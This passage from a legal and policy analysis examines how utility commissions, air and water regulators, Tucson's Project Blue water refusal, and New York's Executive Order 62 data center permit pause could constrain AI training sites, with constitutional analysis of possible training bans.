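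Many developers have made the same calculation, and about a quarter of planned American data center capacity is supposed to use on-site power plants. But few of those plants are running yet, and developers who have not secured turbines may get power no sooner than they would from the grid.

### Who gains a veto

A site that is off the grid needs no utility load study and has no utility contract for a commission to reject. Ohio's data center tariff does not apply to electricity that a developer generates for itself. But few large sites are completely independent. Most eventually want a grid connection for backup or growth, and the utility regains its influence when they apply. Ohio's commission also keeps an indirect role because its chair leads the siting board.

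Air regulators gain the most formal authority, since they can refuse a permit or require pollution controls. But they act under a pollution statute, so, like a utility commission, they could not refuse a site just because it trains AI models.

Generating power on site also gives private suppliers leverage over developers. A gigawatt of small turbines needs about 230 million cubic feet of gas a day, and a nearby pipeline may not have the capacity to deliver it. Unlike a utility, a pipeline company with no spare capacity generally has no duty to expand, and a turbine maker can choose its buyers. These suppliers mostly ration by price and order in the queue, so they are a much bigger obstacle for a small developer than for Meta or SpaceX. Williams removed one of these obstacles for Meta by supplying both the power plants and the pipeline expertise.

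Supply-chain problems have delayed xAI more than its regulators have. The company received the permit for its permanent turbines in March 2026, but those problems then held up some of them. The state cited that delay when it let the 13 temporary turbines stay longer. Court documents say the permanent plant will be complete in early 2027, according to Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit*.

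### Delay avoided, and the risk of a shutdown

Air permits have not stopped training at either site, and there is little sign that they have delayed it. In Southaven, xAI avoided a delay by starting without a permit. If it had waited for one, the turbines could not have legally powered Colossus 2 before March 2026, at least five months after the site began computing. Waiting for the permanent plant would have taken more than a year. Those months were valuable in a race between AI companies, so a $45 million penalty might not deter the next developer.

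The siting board reviewed the New Albany plants before construction, and no air permit dispute on the scale of Southaven's appears to have followed. Meta had to wait for Williams to obtain equipment and build the plants, which takes longer than the board's review did.

An injunction in Mississippi could still cause a serious interruption. Only 14 of the 69 temporary turbines had the strongest pollution controls, and together they produce about 180 megawatts. If the court shut down the other 55, xAI would have to run Colossus 2 on those 14, the grid and whatever part of the permanent plant was ready. It would probably have to choose between training new models and serving users of its existing ones. Each permanent turbine that started up would reduce the effect, and a judge might prefer to give xAI a few months to make the change.

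xAI has meanwhile continued to expand. Musk expected one more data center in Southaven to open by the end of November and another in December, as Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported. SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts of data centers under construction across several sites by early November, according to Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*. A shutdown in Southaven would not prevent the company from training at another site that had power.

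## Tucson, Arizona: a city refuses water and the project changes its design

In August 2025, Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, a large data center planned just outside the city limits. The developer switched to a cooling system that uses very little water and began building. The project lost its expected tenant after the switch, and the target for opening its first phase slipped from 2027 to the end of 2028.

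### How annexation would have brought city water

Project Blue's site is 290 acres of desert near the Pima County Fairgrounds. On June 17, 2025, the county's supervisors rezoned the county-owned land and voted 3-2 to sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure. Pima County's *Supervisors approve billion-dollar development deal with data center provider* (2025) describes a campus of up to 2.25 million square feet.

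The sale depended on Tucson annexing the site, which means bringing it inside the city limits. Beale wanted annexation because it would give the campus access to Tucson Water, the city's utility. According to the City of Tucson's *Project Blue*, the first phase would have used drinking water for cooling for less than two years and then switched to reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. This site and a second one inside the city would together have used about 1,910 acre-feet a year, or 6 percent of the city's reclaimed supply. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, or 1.23 million liters.

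City staff had negotiated fairly protective terms. Beale would have built an 18-mile pipeline for reclaimed water, at a cost News From The States put at $100 million. The company would also have offset all the water it used, either by funding conservation or by paying about $750 per acre-foot, which comes to $1.4 million a year at full demand. The draft agreement capped each site's water use, and the city could have shut off the water if Beale broke the terms.

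### The refusal and the redesign

Many residents objected to how much water and electricity the project would use and to the nondisclosure agreements that had kept its details secret. On August 6, the mayor and council voted unanimously against annexation. That meant giving up the pipeline, an estimated $97 million in city tax revenue over ten years, and the contractual limits on Beale's water use.

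The council's vote did not undo the county's rezoning. Opponents argued that the county could refuse to complete the sale without annexation, but Beale replied that the annexation condition protected the buyer and that the buyer had waived it. Supervisor Matt Heinz, who supported the project, said blocking the sale would almost certainly lead to a lawsuit, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). The sale closed on December 24, and opponents sued the county over alleged violations of the open meetings law, as AZ Luminaria (2026) reported.

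Beale meanwhile redesigned the campus around air cooling, with a closed loop of recirculating water. Amazon Web Services, long the planned operator, withdrew after the change, though it may have had other reasons. Losing a customer of that size was probably a more serious setback for Beale than losing the water. Beale told state regulators it was confident of finding another customer before the site opened.

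### Power, wells and construction

The state's utility commission approved the project's power contract with Tucson Electric Power by a 4-1 vote on December 3, 2025. The ten-year contract sets minimum monthly bills and makes the customer pay for equipment that serves only the campus. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson said that if the commission had refused, the utility's existing rates for large customers would have applied without those protections (Arizona Corporation Commission, 2025).

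Attorney General Kris Mayes asked for a rehearing. She objected that the contract appeared to let the utility and its customer set their own rates without the commission's oversight, according to *Attorney General Kris Mayes Contests Utility Regulators Hasty Approval*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office. The commission took no action within 20 days, which automatically denied her request and the others. The utility expects to supply 286 megawatts by 2028, much less than the largest AI clusters use, so the first phase could train a frontier model only as part of a group of linked sites.

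The campus still needed some water for bathrooms and fire protection. In January 2026 the Arizona Department of Water Resources approved two wells, which can together pump up to 96.5 acre-feet a year. The law firm Gammage & Burnham says the permits rely on three grandfathered groundwater rights, which preserve uses that began before the state regulated groundwater in the area. The department found no effect on nearby wells, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

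That spring, Tucson discovered that Beale's contractor had drawn about two acre-feet of city water for construction under a routine temporary permit. The city revoked the permit and asked Beale to replace the water. Beale told Tucson Spotlight that it was getting non-potable water from another source.

By December 2026, crews had cleared the land and drilled the wells, and Beale said it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Pima County had become more cautious by then, and in September its supervisors narrowly adopted a 120-day pause on data center projects (Cree, 2026, *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium*). The pause probably came too late to affect a campus already under construction.

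### Tucson's rule for large water users

Thirteen days after refusing annexation, the council adopted *Ordinance No. 12188* (City of Tucson, 2025). It covers new customers that expect to average at least 7.48 million gallons a month, or about 275 acre-feet a year, and existing customers that need a larger meter to use that much.

Applicants must submit a water conservation plan and estimate their daily, monthly and annual demand. These documents are public records, so an applicant cannot keep its water needs as quiet as Project Blue's developer did. Staff consider whether the city has enough water, whether the economic benefit justifies the use, and whether the applicant will meet at least 30 percent of its needs with reclaimed water. They can change that percentage for sites where the reclaimed system is hard to reach. The council then votes to approve the application, deny it or send it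 back for more information.

An approved plan becomes a binding contract. A customer may not exceed its approved annual water use by more than 20 percent and must update its conservation plan every five years. Penalties start at up to twice the monthly charge for the water used in violation and rise to 20 times for repeated or long violations. The city can also suspend service or install a flow restrictor.

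A data center that evaporates 1.8 liters of water per kilowatt-hour would reach the threshold at about 22 megawatts. But the well permits for the redesigned Project Blue allow about a third of the threshold amount, so a similar campus inside the city would not need the council's approval under this ordinance. The rule gives developers a strong reason to choose dry cooling and leaves the city little control over those that do.

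### Evaporative, closed-loop and air cooling

Almost all the electricity a computer chip uses turns into heat, which the cooling system must carry outdoors. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) describes the system as a series of loops. One loop takes heat from the chips, using either air or liquid, and another releases it outside. Some data centers have a third loop between these two, with a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine.

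The outdoor stage largely determines how much water the site consumes:

- An *evaporative* system sprays warm water through moving air. Some of the water evaporates and carries the heat away, so the operator must keep replacing it.
- A *dry cooler* blows outdoor air over sealed pipes, much like a car radiator. It consumes almost no water after the first filling but usually needs more electricity.
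- A *hybrid* system runs dry for most of the year and uses evaporation on hot days.

The term *closed-loop* can therefore be misleading. The liquid in one set of pipes recirculates, but the site may still cool that liquid by evaporating water. Meta's campus in Indiana has closed-loop liquid cooling at its servers and will still need up to 8 million gallons of water a day when complete, according to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026). A county that wants to limit water use should ask how the site releases its heat outdoors.

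AI chips may make dry cooling easier because some can be cooled with fairly warm liquid. Masanet calculates that if the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C (104°F). Tucson is hotter than that on many summer afternoons, so a site there would still need chillers for part of the year.

### Water for one gigawatt

A common estimate for evaporative cooling is 1.8 liters of water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour of electricity that the computing equipment uses. One gigawatt of equipment running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At that rate, it consumes about 15.8 billion liters, or 12,800 acre-feet, which is 40 percent of Tucson's reclaimed water supply.

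Measured rates for closed-loop sites are scarce because many operators do not publish water use for individual sites. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives company-wide figures for 2024, which average sites with different cooling systems. The lowest figures give a rough idea of what a site can achieve with little evaporation. The table also includes a hybrid system from a two-year trial by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, and a figure for Project Blue, calculated by dividing its permitted pumping by 286 megawatts of continuous use.

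| Basis for the rate | Liters per kilowatt-hour | Acre-feet a year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Common estimate for evaporative cooling | 1.8 | 12,800 |
| Highest company average, 2024 | 1.36 | 9,700 |
| Hybrid system in the trial | 0.70 | 5,000 |
| Lowest average among five very large operators, 2024 | 0.10 | 710 |
| Lowest company average, 2024 | 0.06 | 430 |
| Project Blue's permit limit | 0.048 | 340 |

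The choice of cooling can reduce on-site water consumption by more than 95 percent. Filling the pipes at a one-gigawatt site would add only about 4 to 12 acre-feet of one-time use, scaling up from Masanet's estimate for a 100-megawatt site.

Power plants also consume water, often in a different river basin from the data center. In Masanet's review, most types of plant consume between zero and 5 liters per kilowatt-hour. Estimates for hydropower are much higher and depend heavily on how analysts count evaporation from reservoirs. If the plants consume 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, and cooling and other overhead add 10 percent to the site's electricity use, generating power for the 1-gigawatt site consumes another 7,800 acre-feet a year. Wind power would bring that figure close to zero.

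### The electricity cost of saving water

Han and colleagues compare two Nevada data centers run by the same company. The one that relied mostly on non-evaporative cooling used 6.4 to 10.2 percent more electricity per unit of computing over the year. For a site that would otherwise draw 1,100 megawatts, that would add 70 to 112 megawatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra power would cost $49 million to $79 million a year, a minor expense for a site of this size.

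Generating the extra electricity would also use 500 to 800 acre-feet of water a year at power plants, assuming 1 liter per kilowatt-hour, compared with as much as 12,800 saved on site. The tradeoff is worse if dry cooling is inefficient or the power comes from a drier region. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) modeled much larger energy penalties and concluded that dry cooling makes most sense when a site's total electricity use is no more than 1.5 times what its computers use.

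The main difficulty with dry cooling is that it needs the most extra power on hot afternoons, when the grid is most strained. Han and colleagues cite company disclosures that evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25 to 35 percent at summer peaks. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* applies the same range only to electricity used for cooling, which would make the saving much smaller. In either case, a site already at the limit of its grid connection might have to slow its computing on the hottest days, add batteries or generate more of its own power.

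### Who controls water

A city utility controls its treated water and the pipes that deliver it, and it sometimes refuses a data center because it cannot meet the demand on the hottest day. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 megawatts of evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at peak, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. In the last national survey, from 2006, the average American water system had 0.72 million gallons a day of spare treatment capacity. Even a site that evaporates water for a few weeks a year can need more than a small town's system can supply.

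State law governs rivers and groundwater. In most eastern states, landowners beside a river may make reasonable use of it, though large withdrawals often require a permit. Most western states give priority to whoever first put the water to use. A data center company there can buy an old right from a farmer and ask the state to approve the new use. Texas generally lets landowners pump the groundwater beneath their land, but local groundwater districts can require permits and limit pumping.

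Arizona regulates groundwater most strictly in designated areas, including the one around Tucson. There, a city's refusal to supply water can help a company get a groundwater permit. This Is Tucson quoted a description of the process in a draft report from the Kyl Center, a water policy institute at Arizona State University. An applicant whose industrial site is within three miles of a water provider's territory must first ask that provider for service. If the provider refuses and the project meets the other legal tests, the state must issue a permit, which can last up to 50 years. The rules protect neighboring wells, but the aquifer can still decline.

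Arizona has less control over groundwater in many rural areas. In November 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the water department's power to block expanded irrigation in certain places, according to Fischer's *Court sides with Arizona in key ruling for groundwater regulation* (2026). That power limits new farmland but would not by itself stop a data center's wells.

Regulators also control wastewater. Evaporation leaves minerals behind in the cooling water, so operators must regularly drain some of it. They need the local sewer utility's permission to discharge it into the sewer, or a permit under the federal Clean Water Act to release it into a river. The Indiana campus received 4 million gallons a day of sewer capacity along with its 8 million gallons a day of water. A sewer utility without spare capacity could therefore hold up a site with evaporative cooling, but it would have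 much less influence over one with dry cooling.

### Where a refusal of water can stop a site

A city's refusal to supply water can stop a project by itself only if the site has no other lawful source and cannot switch to a cooling system that uses much less. A site that lacks the kind of groundwater rights Project Blue has might buy reclaimed water, or switch cooling systems and truck in the small amount it still needs. It has fewer options if it lacks the electricity for dry cooling or if its power plant needs water.

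No large AI site appears to have failed because of water alone. Fort Spunky in Hood County, Texas, came close, but the county also revoked its approval.

Officials support Meta's campus in Lebanon, Indiana, and it has secured 8 million gallons of water a day, but the region must build new supply lines and treatment capacity before it can deliver that water. Han and colleagues report that the campus may not be able to run at full capacity until the water arrives in 2031.

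A newspaper reported that an Oracle data center project in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, would need a million gallons of water a day. The developers then replaced the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, which use far less water. According to Michigan Public (2026), Oracle now says the data center and fuel cells will use about 11 million gallons of recirculating non-potable water, or about 11 days' use at the rate first reported. Many residents distrust the new figure.

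Groundwater was among the main objections to La Osa, a proposed campus of up to 1 gigawatt in Pinal County, Arizona, between Tucson and Phoenix. The developer cut the project's size by 80 percent and offered to limit its use of fresh water to 600 acre-feet a year, less than a twentieth of what an evaporative site of that size might consume. County supervisors still rejected the rezoning 4-1 in August 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Hart. Opponents also raised noise, air quality and damage to desert habitat, which a better cooling system could not fully address. The county did not need to show that the water was unavailable, because it could refuse to change the zoning.

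A much larger Arizona case was still undecided in early December 2026. SpaceX wants to build a 6-gigawatt AI data center near Willcox, in rural Cochise County. With evaporative cooling at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, a site of that size could consume about 77,000 acre-feet of water a year. The chair of the county board said SpaceX had promised to use no groundwater, according to Focal News' *Cochise County Chair* (2026). County staff recommended a permit despite heavy public opposition. *Cochise County staff backs SpaceX’s $50B AI data center near Willcox* (Davis, 2026) gave December 9 as the hearing date.

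### Whether a developer can force a city to supply water

A city usually has no duty to sell water outside its limits unless it has agreed to or has acted as the public utility for that area. In 1983 a California appeals court let Santa Rosa refuse a sewer connection outside the city because the development conflicted with its plan for compact growth. Colorado's Supreme Court was stricter in *Robinson v. City of Boulder* (1976). It held that because Boulder had acted as the utility for an area outside its limits, the city could refuse service there only for utility-related reasons, such as a lack of capacity. The court later retreated from that reasoning.

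Tucson Water already serves many customers outside the city, which a developer nearby could cite in a dispute over service. But Project Blue had asked to join the city, and annexation is a political decision that courts rarely order. A dispute could also take years, while changing the cooling system let Beale start construction within months. A city has a stronger duty to treat customers fairly inside its limits. Tucson's ordinance helps it meet that duty by applying the same threshold to every industry and listing the factors staff must consider.

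### Takings claims over water rights

A developer that never had a right to city water has a weak claim that a refusal took its property. An owner of water rights has a stronger claim, though how strong depends on the state. In *Edwards Aquifer Authority v. Day* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court held that landowners own the groundwater beneath their land and may be entitled to compensation if regulation goes too far. A Texas groundwater district that barred a data center from pumping any groundwater could face a claim for compensation.

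Arizona gives landowners less protection. In *Town of Chino Valley v. City of Prescott* (1981), its Supreme Court upheld the state's groundwater law and held that landowners do not own groundwater until they pump it. The state can therefore regulate pumping without paying every affected owner. If it cancelled a grandfathered right, such as one of those behind Project Blue's wells, the owner would have a better argument for compensation than someone seeking a new permit.

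### *Sporhase* and groundwater as an article of commerce

The Constitution also limits how far a state can reserve its water for its own residents. In *Sporhase v. Nebraska* (1982), farmers pumped water from a well in Nebraska to irrigate adjoining land in Colorado. Nebraska required a permit to export groundwater and allowed exports only to states that let their own groundwater go to Nebraska. Colorado did not. The Supreme Court held 7-2 that groundwater is an article of commerce and struck down the reciprocity requirement as a barrier to interstate trade. It accepted Nebraska's other conditions, which protected conservation and public welfare, and recognized that a state may sometimes favor its own residents in a shortage.

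*Sporhase* would matter most if a data center near a state border wanted to pipe in water from the other side, because the neighboring state could not ban the export just to keep an economic advantage. The decision is much less useful to a company that wants to pump and evaporate water in the same state, because a limit on that use is not an export ban. It would help more if officials refused water only to out-of-state companies, since a pumping limit that applied equally to local companies would be much harder to challenge.

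Tucson could also argue in its defense that it may choose the customers for water it has treated and delivered. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota favor its own residents when selling cement from a state-owned plant, because the state was acting as a seller rather than a regulator. The argument is weaker for untreated groundwater, since the Court emphasized that cement is a manufactured product and not a natural resource.

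Agreements between states can also override the usual limits on water export bans. In *Tarrant Regional Water District v. Herrmann* (2013), a Texas water district challenged Oklahoma laws that restricted its access to water across the border. The Court ruled unanimously for Oklahoma because a compact approved by Congress had divided the river's water among the states. A developer whose data center depended on water from another state would therefore have to check any compact that covers it before relying on *Sporhase*.

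## New York: a statewide permit pause compared with a ban on AI training

In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause permits for large data centers statewide. Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the pause about six weeks after the legislature passed a bill for a broader one, which she had neither signed nor vetoed by early December. Neither measure bans AI training. Because both act through environmental permits, they are easier to defend in court than a training ban would be, but they do not stop training at existing clusters.

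### What Executive Order 62 pauses

Executive Order 62, which Hochul signed on July 14, covers data centers that use or could use at least 50 megawatts. A site of that size typically has at least 150,000 square feet, according to Cuddy & Feder's *New York's First-in-Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*. The order exempts facilities that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care, including Empire AI, the state's academic computing consortium.

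The order directs the Department of Environmental Conservation to leave certain applications undecided, including those for any discretionary permit, approval or license to build or expand a covered data center (Kosek and Lee, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026). A permit is discretionary if the department can use its own judgment to refuse it or attach conditions. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), the pause applies to new applications and to any that the department had not declared complete before July 14. Having started construction does not exempt a developer whose application is incomplete.

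The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which staffs the state's utility commission, finishes a *generic environmental impact statement*. This kind of study examines an entire industry instead of a single project. It must cover data centers' energy demand, water use, air pollution and noise, as well as their effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects it to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). A similar statewide study of high-volume hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting natural gas, took New York from 2008 to 2015. The state withheld permits for fracturing during the study and then banned the practice.

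Towns can still approve or refuse data centers during the pause. A project that needs no discretionary state permit may be able to proceed on local approvals alone, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). A frontier training cluster is unlikely to benefit, because its backup generators or gas turbines would almost certainly need a state air permit.

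Utilities can also keep studying new connections. The order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in the state grid operator's queue as of May 2026, including more than 8 gigawatts added in 2025. If New York resembles Ohio, many of those requests are speculative, and the pause is delaying much less construction than the queue total would imply. The order also sets up a working group on grid connections and directs the Department of Public Service to consider a fund through which data centers would help pay for grid upgrades.

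A developer's best argument against the order may be that the governor lacked the power to issue it. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down a governor's order that required state employees to disclose their finances, because the legislature had not authorized it. New York law also sets deadlines for the environmental department to handle applications, often 15 days to decide whether one is complete, and a developer could argue that a governor cannot suspend them.

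The state could answer that an application is not complete until the project's own environmental review has reached a certain stage. The order has also paused those project reviews, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Whether a governor can pause them by order is a close question, but no developer appears to have challenged the pause in court by early December 2026.

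### The legislature's bill and Maine's veto

The legislature passed its own pause, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on June 4. The vote was 44-16 in the Senate and 102-39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Maine's legislature had passed a similar measure in April.

| | Executive Order 62 | New York bill | Maine bill |
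|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest site covered | 50 MW | 20 MW | 20 MW |
| What it pauses | Discretionary state environmental permits | All new approvals from the state environmental department | State and municipal permits |
| When the pause ends | When the state finishes its study | One year after the law takes effect | November 1, 2027 |
| Main exception for projects under way | Applications complete before July 14, 2026 | Sites where construction has begun | The governor wanted one for a project in Jay |
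| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Passed but unsigned | Vetoed |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would do much more than pause permits. It would require utilities to create a separate rate class for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, so that other customers do not pay for serving them. Data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources starting in 2030, and 90 percent starting in 2040. Large new sites would also have to pay for improvements in their host towns.

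The bill is weaker than the order in one respect, because its pause ends after a year while the state has 18 months to finish the accompanying study. Permits could therefore resume six months before officials had the results. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, Assemblymember Anna Kelles welcomed Hochul's decision to keep the order's pause in place until the review is complete. The bill also defines a data center as a site that receives or has requested electricity, gas or water service from a utility or municipality. A campus with its own wells and power plant might fall outside that definition, although a gas-fired plant would need a fuel supplier that did not count as a utility.

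New York's legislative leaders can hold a bill for months before sending it to the governor. In November, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the data center bill, argued that the election results had strengthened the case for more safeguards. Critics warned that New York could lose investment to other states, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). On December 2, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul.

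Governor Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium bill on April 24, although she agreed that a moratorium was appropriate. She wrote in her veto message that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center in Jay, a town whose paper mill had closed in 2023 (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings and its water and electrical equipment, and expected to create at least 100 permanent jobs.

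The bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override Governor Mills's veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Mills promised to create a study commission by executive order instead. On the same day, she signed a law that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives (Office of the Governor of Maine, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). Her veto is therefore weak evidence of how Maine would treat a project without strong local support.

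### One site under three kinds of restriction

Suppose a company wants to build a one-gigawatt training campus in a town in upstate New York. The town could pause data center applications, as Hill County did in Texas, because towns and cities, rather than counties, control most zoning in New York. The state could hold the company's environmental permits under Executive Order 62. Or the legislature could ban training a model with more than a set amount of computation, which no state appears to have done.

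| | Town pause | Executive Order 62 | Ban on frontier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must prove about the site | It fits the town's definition of a data center | It can use 50 MW and lacked a complete application on July 14 | Someone used it for a training run above the legal limit |
| Main evidence | Site plans | The permit application | Computing logs, chip records and employees' testimony |
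| Who is likely to sue | The developer, or neighbors if the town lets a project through | An applicant, or environmental groups if the state issues a permit | AI companies and their trade groups |
| How a developer avoids it | Choose another town | Build below 50 MW or in another state | Train in another state or stay under the limit |

A town must be able to justify a pause on permits. In *Belle Harbor Realty v. Kerr* (1974), New York's highest court let New York City stop a building project because the local sewers were inadequate. The court required a city doing this to show that it is responding to a serious need, that the measure is likely to help, and that it is working on a lasting solution. A town whose wells or roads could not support a gigawatt campus could meet that test with an engineer's report, but general worry about AI would not be enough.

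Local disputes can also go on for years. The town board in Lansing proposed a moratorium that would have stopped a data center planned by TeraWulf. It withdrew the proposal in November 2025, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Lansing Board Withdraws Ordinance That Would Have Stalled TeraWulf Data Center* (2025).

The community groups FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now responded in January with a *Verified Petition* (2026), which challenges the town zoning board's decision to classify the data center as an allowed use. They filed it under Article 78, New York's usual procedure for contesting official decisions, and a judge has let the challenge proceed, according to 607NewsNow's *Court rules lawsuit against TeraWulf, Lansing ZBA can move forward*. By November 2026 Lansing was moving toward a ban after all, and TeraWulf had sued the town over records requests.

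The environmental department can apply the permit pause in Executive Order 62 with almost no investigation, because applicants have to describe their own generators and power demand. That also makes the threshold easy to plan around. A company could build several linked 49-megawatt sites in different places, though the state might treat neighboring sites as a single project. It could also claim the exemption for research, but a commercial AI company would probably lose that argument because the order's examples include academic facilities.

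A developer may have trouble using the courts to speed up the study. In 2014 a state judge dismissed suits by landowners and a gas company's bankruptcy trustee who wanted New York to finish its fracking review, ruling that the plaintiffs lacked standing.

**The training ban.** A ban would be much harder to enforce. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York could adopt the same number as its limit. A one-gigawatt campus might hold 500,000 chips, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 35 percent of that in practice, the calculation is:

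- The campus performs 500,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 4.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second.
- It reaches 10²⁶ operations in about 230,000 seconds, or a little over two and a half days.

An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a training run, so the state would need access to the company's computing records or help from someone inside the company. It would also have to decide whether the ban covers later training of an existing model, and how to treat a run divided among several states.

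A training run at a 49-megawatt site, just below the threshold in Hochul's order, could reach 10²⁶ operations in about eight weeks on the same assumptions. The permit pause would not stop that run, but a training ban would forbid it.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that states cannot discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

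A state law that treats out-of-state business worse than local business is almost always invalid. In *Philadelphia v. New Jersey* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept most other states' waste out of New Jersey's landfills while leaving them open to local waste. A discriminatory law can survive if the state has a legitimate purpose that it cannot achieve any other way. In *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), the Court applied that test and upheld Maine's ban on imported baitfish, which might carry parasites.

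Executive Order 62 applies the same threshold to companies from New York and elsewhere. Most of the companies it affects may have their headquarters in other states, but that does not make it discriminatory. In *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil producers and refiners from running gas stations, even though Maryland had no producers or refiners. A developer could object that the exemption for Empire AI favors New York's own institutions, but the state could reply that a university from another state can use the general exemption for research.

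Courts apply a more lenient test to laws that do not discriminate. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an even-handed law is valid unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits." In that case, Arizona wanted a company to pack its Arizona-grown cantaloupes in the state instead of at its plant in California, so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. This would have required a new $200,000 plant, and the Court ruled for the company.

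A developer challenging New York's pause would emphasize the cost of delay and the national shortage of sites with enough power. It could also argue that similar pauses in many states would together choke off an interstate industry. But a company can build in Ohio and sell its AI services to New Yorkers over the internet, so the pause moves some construction without closing New York's market. The benefits to the state's grid, water and air are plainly local, and New York should win fairly easily when a court weighs them against the burden on interstate commerce.

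*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes such a challenge harder still. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm was. Almost all the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against other states but argued that a state's law may not mainly regulate conduct in other states. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

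The producers also lost their *Pike* claim, 5-4, but the majority did not agree on why. Some justices thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty, and some thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The test still applies, but a developer now needs to show more than higher costs and a disrupted business plan.

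A rule about land or permits is safer than one about where a model comes from or who uses it, as a few possible laws illustrate:

- If New York banned the sale of all models trained above a certain limit, wherever the training took place, the law would resemble California's pork rule and would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge.
- If it banned only models trained in other states, the law would discriminate openly and would almost certainly fail.
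- If it let a cluster operate only to serve New Yorkers, the law would resemble the New Hampshire order that the Court struck down in *New England Power v. New Hampshire* (1982), which stopped a company from exporting hydroelectric power.
- If it punished a company for a training run in Texas that had no connection to New York, the company could argue that New York was directly regulating another state's affairs, and *Ross* does not protect a law that goes that far.

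Courts can also strike down zoning rules that target a kind of owner. In *Island Silver & Spice v. Islamorada* (2008), a federal appeals court struck down a Florida village's size limits on chain stores. The limits effectively kept out national chains, and the village could not show that they served a legitimate local purpose. A town that restricted only data centers belonging to national technology companies would run a similar risk.

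A ban on training within New York would be even-handed if it applied to everyone in the state. Its weakness under *Pike* would be its small local benefit. The legislature might fear that a powerful model could help someone attack the power grid, but New Yorkers would face nearly the same danger if the model were trained in Ohio. The state could answer that it may refuse to host an activity it considers reckless, much as California may ban the sale of pork it considers cruelly produced. That answer would probably be enough after *Ross*, but a measured water shortage would give a judge firmer evidence of a local benefit.

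### Free speech

AI companies could also argue that a ban on training violates the First Amendment because it stops them from making models that produce text and images. Their best precedent may be *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink newspapers used, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. Chips and electricity are inputs to a language model in roughly the same way that paper and ink are inputs to a newspaper.

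New York could cite *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let the state close an adult bookstore because customers were using it for prostitution. The law targeted illegal conduct on the premises, not books. A permit pause is much closer to *Arcara* because it applies to data centers that store bank records as well as those that train language models. A training ban is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, especially if legislators justify it by the text models might produce rather than by what models can do, such as breaking into computer systems.

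Hochul has taken free-speech objections to AI laws seriously. In November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have made AI companies warn users that answers might be wrong. Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* that she feared the bill would cover artistic content and conflict with the First Amendment. A permit pause avoids that problem because it does not require companies to give users any message.

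### If the real purpose is to stop AI training

Suppose a town board refuses to rezone land for the gigawatt campus. Its written decision cites noise and a water shortage, but one member says she voted no because advanced AI could kill everyone. Whether her motive matters depends mostly on who made the decision and which law gave them the power to make it.

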